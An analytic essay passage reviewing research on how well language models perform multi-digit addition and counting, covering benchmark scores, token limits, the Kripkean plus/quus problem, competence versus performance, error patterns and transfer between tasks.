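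Written working also gets longer as the sum does, and a model may not finish it. Dalton found that the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct often failed to finish six-digit problems, in some cases even with a very large token allowance. Dalton excluded a related version trained for longer reasoning because its token use grew faster than the number of digits. Dalton's figure for the gain from written steps leaves out unfinished answers, so it may overstate the benefit to someone who needs an answer every time.

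Running code helps far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only model in Bie and colleagues' test whose accuracy did not drop substantially by 100 digits, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It still made some mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. This largely solves the problem for users, but the score then measures the model's ability to run code and copy a long number.

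### Addition in unfamiliar notation

The rule for adding does not depend on which symbols stand for the digits or which number comes first. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give the same answer to A + B and B + A, and whether they can still add when other symbols replace the digits, such as *y* for 7. The numbers ranged from 0 to 2^64, which has 20 digits.

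*Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?*, an earlier version of the work, reports that leading models of early 2025 were 73.8% to 99.8% accurate on addition with ordinary digits. In a later summary of research on generalisation failures, Yan reports that models good at standard addition did poorly with unfamiliar symbols or gave different answers when the operands were swapped.

The poor results with new symbols are evidence that the models have not learned a rule they can apply to any notation. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot carry, because a model also has to look up every symbol in a key, keep track of the key and translate the answer back. It could fail at any of these steps and still have a sound procedure for adding ordinary digits. Only a separate test of translation can show whether the errors come from translating or from carrying.

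The rate at which a model gives different answers to A + B and B + A also needs a baseline. If a model gets 95% of sums right and its mistakes are random, the two answers will differ about 10% of the time. A rate near 10% therefore adds no information beyond the accuracy score. A much higher rate would suggest that the order of the numbers causes mistakes, while a much lower rate would mean that the model fails on the same pairs in either order.

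*Semantic Deception: When Reasoning Models Can't Compute an Addition* (2025) makes the notation even harder by placing the sums in contexts whose meanings distract from the calculation. It reports that reasoning models can fail at addition under these conditions. These failures may reflect difficulty interpreting the question, and the models may be well able to do the sums themselves.

### Totals that are wrong by exactly 100

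Language models can also make mistakes when they only have to add one repeatedly. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy again fell abruptly, from above 80% to below 20% within a span about a tenth as long as the capacity.

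Beyond that point, many wrong totals were off by a round number, often close to 100. The clearest case was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors. To test whether the model drops the hundred when it writes out the answer, Dai and Fan repeated the test with other answer formats. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when the model answered in words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. Writing the final answer is therefore not the cause, though the model may have slipped earlier in its reasoning.

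A missed carry would have this effect. A model that counts 198, 199, 100, 101 ends up exactly 100 short, with the last two digits right. Dai and Fan did not observe the step where the model drops the hundred, so this is only one possible explanation.

The separator between items can also affect how far a model counts. One leading model counted the letter *a* correctly up to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that reasoning doesn't help because the items are identical, so a model cannot connect a note such as "50 so far" to a place in the string.

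Adding one is much easier when the model can read the current number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models wrote a counter and read it back at every step. The counter remained reliable in conditions where Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had failed to keep a running total, a task that required looking up a value and adding two-digit numbers at each step. Inserting blocks of extra text still disrupted the counter more than it disrupted the work within each step.

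### Scores from 2026

Arithmetic scores go out of date quickly, and some were unreliable from the start. *LLM Mental Math*, by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025), informally tests models on seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. In May 2025, no model got the nine-digit product right. On 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each answered all seven problems correctly five times in a row. Smaller models still varied widely; Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10 of 35 answers right.

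Part of this improvement may come from a change in the grading. The exact product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, has too many digits for JavaScript's ordinary numbers, so the 2025 check compared answers with a rounded product, which a correct answer would not have matched. sanand0 fixed the error in 2026 but did not rerun the older models.

In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave leading commercial and open-weight models 20 sums at each of five lengths. Mohsenvand ran the tests on 31 October 2026, with one sum per prompt, reasoning set high and a limit of 32,768 output tokens. The table shows how many of the 20 sums each model got exactly right at each length. The last row shows a model from the same paper that Mohsenvand ran separately with reasoning on.

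| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
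| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes at 100 digits, the longest sums in Bie and colleagues' test. They also got every multiplication problem right, including those with two 20-digit numbers, the largest tested. Each model attempted only 20 problems of each size, so a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. If the three models are equally accurate, their combined 60 correct answers out of 60 at 100 digits lower that limit to about 5%. The sums were random, so they contained few long carry chains.

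Some of the steep falls in the table occur because models run out of tokens. At 1,000 digits, the limit allows about 33 tokens per column, which may not be enough for a model that reasons through every column in detail. Running out accounts for 8 of Gemini 4 Argon's 11 failures at that length and 17 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 18. A token limit can therefore make accuracy fall steeply even if the model's error rate per column stays the same. Token limits probably do not explain the steep falls that Wanda Hou and colleagues found, because they excluded unreadable replies, and counting those as wrong moved their half-accuracy lengths by at most 5%.

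GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 never ran out of tokens, and they showed no clear sudden drop in accuracy up to 1,000 digits. Together they got 37 of 40 sums right at 300 digits and 36 of 40 at 1,000. If the error rate per column were the same at both lengths, the 300-digit result would predict about 31 correct sums at 1,000 digits, but seven errors in total are too few to tell whether the rate changed.

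Those seven wrong answers looked like any others. They differed from the correct sums in 1 to 637 digits. One wrong digit could come from a single mistake in adding a column or carrying, whereas hundreds of wrong digits suggest that the model lost or repeated part of a number and misaligned everything beyond it. The two kinds of error that Bie and colleagues found in the models of 2025 may therefore persist at greater lengths, although Mohsenvand did not classify the mistakes this way.

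The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did worse when it reasoned before answering. It got 23 of the 220 sums and products right when it answered directly, all of them short products. When it reasoned first, it got 3 right and failed the other 217 because it ran out of tokens.

Mohsenvand then trained an add-on for the same small model and had the model work on one column at a time. An ordinary program lays out the sum, shows the model an image of the two digits and the carry, writes down its answer and moves to the next column. The model got all 100 sums right this way, including those with 1,000 digits. Addition can produce only 242 different images, including those with blank cells, and Mohsenvand checked the model's answer to every one.

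## What a pass or a failure shows about the learned rule

Mohsenvand could check all 242 inputs that the one-column model would ever receive. A model that reads whole sums has infinitely many possible inputs, so any claim about the rule it has learned goes beyond its test scores.

### From the tested lengths to every length

The best-known version of this problem comes from a 1982 book on Wittgenstein by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply it to language models. Suppose that someone who has never added a number as large as 57 now has to work out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

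*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person makes 125 the answer that agrees with their earlier use of "plus".

Kripke replies that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which answers count as right. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also appeals to the social norms of language. These norms are enough to grade an addition test, since everyone agrees on what the plus sign means. But as Barman and colleagues point out, they don't explain what produces a model's answers or show whether the model will keep answering correctly.

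Networks can easily learn or contain rules like quus. One such rule works out each carry from only five columns. Another is in the 20-parameter AdderBoard entry, which adds ten-digit numbers perfectly but cannot line up 20-digit ones. Testing at more lengths eliminates some of these rules but always leaves others.

However, researchers have more evidence about a network than the sceptic has about the speaker. The weights and the computer's arithmetic determine the network's answer to every possible sum, so there is a fact about whether those answers follow addition or a quus-like rule. Barman and colleagues object to a similar reply about dispositions, arguing that one cannot tell a disposition to add from a disposition to "quadd". That problem is serious for someone who sees only the answers, but less so for someone who can also examine how the network computes them.

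Interventions can rule out particular explanations of how a model adds. If changing a carry that starts ten columns away changes the answer digit that it should, the model is not using a five-column rule for that sum. Finding the right information inside a model is much weaker evidence about the rule it uses. When Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B extra numerical features and training targets, a probe's accuracy at reading the last digit of a sum from its activations rose from 12.7% to 84.8%. Yet the model, which had trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got only 0.1% of sums right at 18 and 19 digits.

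A design that applies the same parameters to every column excludes far more. Wei argues that any system that generalises fully must work this way, with each update depending only on nearby positions. Such a network cannot have one rule for the sixth column and another for the seventh. If its column rule has finitely many cases, one can check them all and then reason by induction:

1. The units column receives a carry of 0, which is correct.
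2. If a column receives the correct carry, the checked rule gives the correct digit and passes the correct carry to the next column.
3. Every column is therefore correct, however many there are.

The proof must also show that the rest of the system brings the right two digits to each column and stops in the right place. This is the hard part for an ordinary transformer, because its attention weights can change with the length of the input. A real computer has limited memory and numerical precision, so "correct at every length" can only describe an idealised version of the network.

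Kripke's sceptic could still ask what "every" means in such a proof, but that doubt applies to every general proof in mathematics, so it is no special reason to distrust a proof about a network. Barman and colleagues raise the same objection to a related argument about learning from ever longer samples.

They go too far in saying that the plus/quus problem predicts a collapse on longer sums. The training sums fit both functions, so the problem predicts neither success nor collapse.

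### From a pass with help to a discovered algorithm

Many of the models that add very long numbers were given column labels or a prescribed set of written steps. Because the experimenters supplied part of the algorithm, one can object to calling this discovery. Barman and colleagues compared different kinds of help on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which they trained on 50,000 sums of up to 20 digits.

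| Help given | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Numerical features and extra training targets | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Column labels like those of Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

They note that the column labels contain no rule for carrying. They think the labels mainly affect how the model extends its finite examples, and that this effect accounts for most of the result.

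The reply is that every learner needs some prior assumptions, and that few people would count as having learned to add if outside help disqualified them, since children get a lot of it. VanLehn's *Arithmetic procedures are induced from examples* argues that pupils learn a procedure mainly from examples rather than by being told it. But the examples in a school exercise book usually have their digits lined up in columns, which gives pupils the same information that the labels give a transformer.

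It is more useful to ask how much the experimenter supplied and how much the model had to learn. By that measure, Patriota's single-column network learned little, Cho and colleagues' models with column labels learned more, and Lee and colleagues' self-trained models, which were shown no columns or carries, learned the most.

An experimenter could partly test where the model's ability comes from by keeping the labels and replacing addition with a made-up column rule of similar difficulty. If the model learned the new rule and applied it to equally long inputs, it must get the alignment from the labels and the rule from the examples. A large drop in performance would suggest that some of its knowledge of ordinary addition came from elsewhere, perhaps pretraining.

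Similar labels can also lead to very different results. With the same training length, McLeish and colleagues' small transformers reached 120 digits using Abacus labels, whereas Qwen3-0.6B scored only 34% at 23 and 24 digits using similar ones. The labels evidently do not give every model a complete solution.

A model can reach the right answer without following the steps it was given. Barman and colleagues gave language models a recursive rule for addition in the prompt. Each step adds the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, puts the new digit in front of the answer so far, and repeats the process on the remaining digits. The models had to write out the state after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but wrote every state correctly in only 24 of those. A correct final sum is therefore poor evidence that a model carried out the prescribed procedure, and the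 written steps need to be scored separately.

### From a failure to the absence of an algorithm

Wei takes the strictest view of failure, arguing that any accuracy below 100% proves that a model has not learned the rule of addition at all. Wei reasons that addition has no exceptions, so a child who understands it would not occasionally answer that 2 + 2 is 5.

The main objection to inferring from a failure that a model hasn't learned the rule comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they manage to do with it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines. English speakers who know the grammar sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses, because their attention lapses or their working memory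 is limited. Other failures do show missing knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English cannot understand Mandarin.

Wei relies on this distinction in calling the human brain the only known system that generalises perfectly to any length. This can be true only of competence, because nobody could add a pair of million-digit numbers by hand without a slip. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this kind of double standard as "anthropofabulation", or scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

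Wei's claim is partly right. A network that makes mistakes does not implement addition exactly, and it is reasonable to demand exactness from a digital system that rounds at each step. But the mistakes alone do not show how close the network's method is to addition.

Language models can also write the correct formula for a problem and then calculate the answer incorrectly. Barman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B turn word problems into formulas and then apply each formula to new numbers. It wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. Of these, it got 181 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with much larger or more complicated ones.

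Almost any failure can be blamed on performance limits, so that explanation needs a test. Firestone describes how psychologists test it. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the right vocal tract for speech taught one sign language instead. It still failed to learn grammar, which strengthened the case that the ability itself was missing. For addition, researchers can raise the token limit, supply column labels or put one sum in each prompt, and see whether accuracy recovers.

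### Wrong procedures and slips

Research on schoolchildren adds the possibility that a learner faithfully follows a wrong procedure. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answered 1345 to 328 + 917. The pupil correctly carried 1 from the units into the tens, but then added the same 1 again in the hundreds, as a program would if it never reset the carry to zero. A child who counts carries on their fingers could make this mistake by forgetting to fold the fingers back.

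Another pupil's teacher had thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. He was in fact writing down the carry and dropping the units digit whenever a column reached ten. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191:

- 5 + 8 = 13, so he wrote 1.
- 7 + 2 = 9, so he wrote 9.
- 9 + 8 = 17, so he wrote 1.
- 2 + 1 = 3, so he wrote 3.

The correct answer is 4803. Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are good at following procedures, but that the procedures are often wrong.

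Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call such a faulty procedure a bug. A bug must predict both which problems the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. They distinguish bugs from slips, which are unintended actions. They also propose that many bugs begin when a pupil reaches a step they cannot carry out, such as taking 1 from a 0 in subtraction, and improvises a way to continue.

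The same standard is useful for networks. Quirke and Barez's one-layer adder had something like a bug, since its limited view of the columns to the right predicted which sums it would get wrong. The table applies the distinction to error patterns from earlier experiments.

| Error pattern | Example | Does it fit a correct procedure carried out unreliably? |
|---|---|---|
| Single wrong digits, spread over all columns | Most runs of Zhou and colleagues at 100 digits | Yes |
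| Failures because the output limit runs out | DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1,000 digits | Yes |
| Failures whenever a carry passes through too many columns | Most Neural GPUs of Price and colleagues | No, it suggests a rule with limited reach |
| Accuracy of zero soon after the training length | Ordinary transformers of Duan and colleagues | Not for the whole task, though the column rule may be intact |
| The first digits match those of a shifted operand | GPT-5 | Possibly, if the shift is an occasional slip |

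A network that always outputs the highest-scoring token will normally repeat its mistake whenever it is given the same sum, so repetition doesn't show whether the mistake is a bug or a slip. An experimenter can test this by changing digits that should not affect the wrong column, such as those far to its left. If the error stays in place, it probably depends on the digits nearby, and if it moves or disappears, it is more like a slip.

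Errors do not always reveal the procedure that produced them. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Networks' errors need not resemble human ones, so diagnosing networks from wrong answers alone may be harder still. Several faults can also occur together, as in Shintani's model.

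### The case for pattern matching

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known argument that transformers match patterns instead of learning procedures. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to four digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of familiar sizes but failed on larger ones. Neither training it on written steps nor continuing to train it long after accuracy had levelled off helped on larger problems.

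Dziri and colleagues then drew each calculation as a graph, in which every intermediate result is a point connected to the numbers that produced it. For each point, they counted how often the full calculation leading to it had appeared in training. These calculations had appeared significantly more often for problems the model got right. They took this as a sign that the model was recognising pieces of familiar calculations and joining them.

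The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, since they had no access to the model's activations. It also does not separate the two explanations very well, because the schoolbook method consists of small familiar calculations too, and a model still learning them would do better on the ones it had practised more. The important question is whether the model can combine these calculations in new ways.

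Their analysis of errors has a similar weakness. A local error is a wrong step from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct step from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, and they interpret this as an inability to combine steps. But suppose a model follows a correct ten-step procedure in which each step uses the previous result, and it makes one mistake, at step three. That produces one local error and up to seven propagation errors, so a model that follows a sound procedure with occasional mistakes should show the same imbalance.

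They also found that on products of four-digit and two-digit numbers, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers came after written steps that contained at least one mistake. This is harder to reconcile with a sound procedure, because the model must often have reached those answers without relying on the steps it wrote, much as Qwen3-32B did with the recursive rule.

They also argue mathematically that accuracy must collapse as problems get longer. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right value with probability at most *c*. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

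*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − *ε* − *c*)*s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*

and over many steps its upper limit approaches *c*/(*c* + *ε*). With *ε* = 1% and *c* = 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. If the model checks its work and corrects half of its wrong results at the next step, *c* is 50% and the limit rises to 98%. Dziri and colleagues assume that *c* is small because a wrong calculation would return to the right value only by chance.

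This result applies to any unreliable calculator, including one that uses the right method, so it isn't evidence of pattern matching. It also doesn't set a minimum for *ε*, which better training can reduce.

Later experiments show that the failures in *Faith and Fate* were not a fixed limit of transformers, although the paper's account of what GPT-3 had learned may still be right. Zhou and colleagues and later teams got transformers to add numbers much longer than those in training, although with help lining up the digits. Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformer mastered four-digit multiplication, and the strongest models in Mohsenvand's multiplication test made no mistakes.

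### From addition to other tasks

Researchers often study addition in the hope of learning about harder tasks. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, tested whether the ability to handle longer problems can pass from one task to another. They trained six-layer transformers on addition with up to 16 digits, together with a related task with up to 32. In one experiment there were two related tasks, which divide addition into parts:

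| Task | Answer for 478 and 356 |
|---|---|
| Add each column and ignore carries | 724 |
| Mark the columns that receive a carry | 110 |
| Full addition | 834 |

Adding the first two answers column by column gives the third. (The models actually read and wrote all numbers units first.)

Models trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When training also included the related tasks, the better runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, often matching the range of those tasks. Training on subtraction with up to 32 digits also helped. The five runs differed widely although they used the same data, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, which no task had covered.

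Addition did not improve when the longer task was to copy the first number of the sum, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. But copying one number does not require the model to line up digits from two numbers, so this control leaves open whether the models had transferred knowledge of arithmetic or only the ability to line up digits. A better control would have the model line up digits without adding them, for example by writing the larger digit in each column.

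Cai and colleagues varied the training lengths for addition and the related task from 4 to 256 digits and found the best transfer when the related task was between half and twice as long as addition. As transfer improved, the two tasks usually came to depend on more similar attention heads. This correlation fits the idea that the tasks share part of the computation but does not establish it, and the control task did not show the same correlation.

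Similar transfer occurred between string tasks and between two ways of solving mazes. Pretraining on ordinary text and code also helped. Cai and colleagues took versions of the language model SmolLM-360M from different stages of pretraining and trained each on addition. Later versions handled longer sums better, although the model had scored almost zero on this form of addition before this training.

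That is evidence of transfer from language to addition, whereas researchers usually hope for the reverse. Cai and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to abstract problem-solving or to tasks that combine several skills. A model that adds longer numbers than it saw in training may therefore do the same for a closely related column task, particularly if it has practised that task at similar lengths, but its success is little evidence that it can write longer proofs or programs.

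### A ladder of claims

The table arranges claims about a model from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate within the trained range | Exact match on new sums of the trained lengths | Duan and colleagues' ordinary transformers, at six digits |
| Accurate at a stated longer length | Exact match at that length, with results for every seed | Cho and colleagues' models with column labels, at 200 digits |
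| Accurate there on hard cases too | Long carry chains, and runs of columns adding up to nine that receive no carry | Hattie Zhou and colleagues' models with index hints and reversed answers, partly, at 50 digits |
| Uses one column procedure at all the tested lengths | Interventions at several lengths that change only the intended digits | Quirke and colleagues' two-layer adders, partly, since they used a separate model for each length |
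| Proved correct at every length | A check of every case of the column rule, and a proof that the rest of the system applies it correctly | Mohsenvand's one-column model, if the program around it is correct |

Going from random sums to hard cases takes little work. For a 200-digit adder, an experimenter could start a carry in the units column and make it travel every distance from 1 to 199 further columns, then repeat each sum without the initial carry. That takes 398 sums, plus some with chains that start in other columns. Showing that a model uses the same procedure throughout takes much more work, because researchers have to find the relevant activations and repeat the interventions at several lengths.

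The ladder leaves out how much of the procedure the model learned for itself, so this must be reported separately at each level. Mohsenvand's model is at the top because ordinary code carries out most of the procedure. Lee and colleagues' self-trained models learned far more of it themselves, but their scores on random sums support only the claim of accuracy at a stated length.
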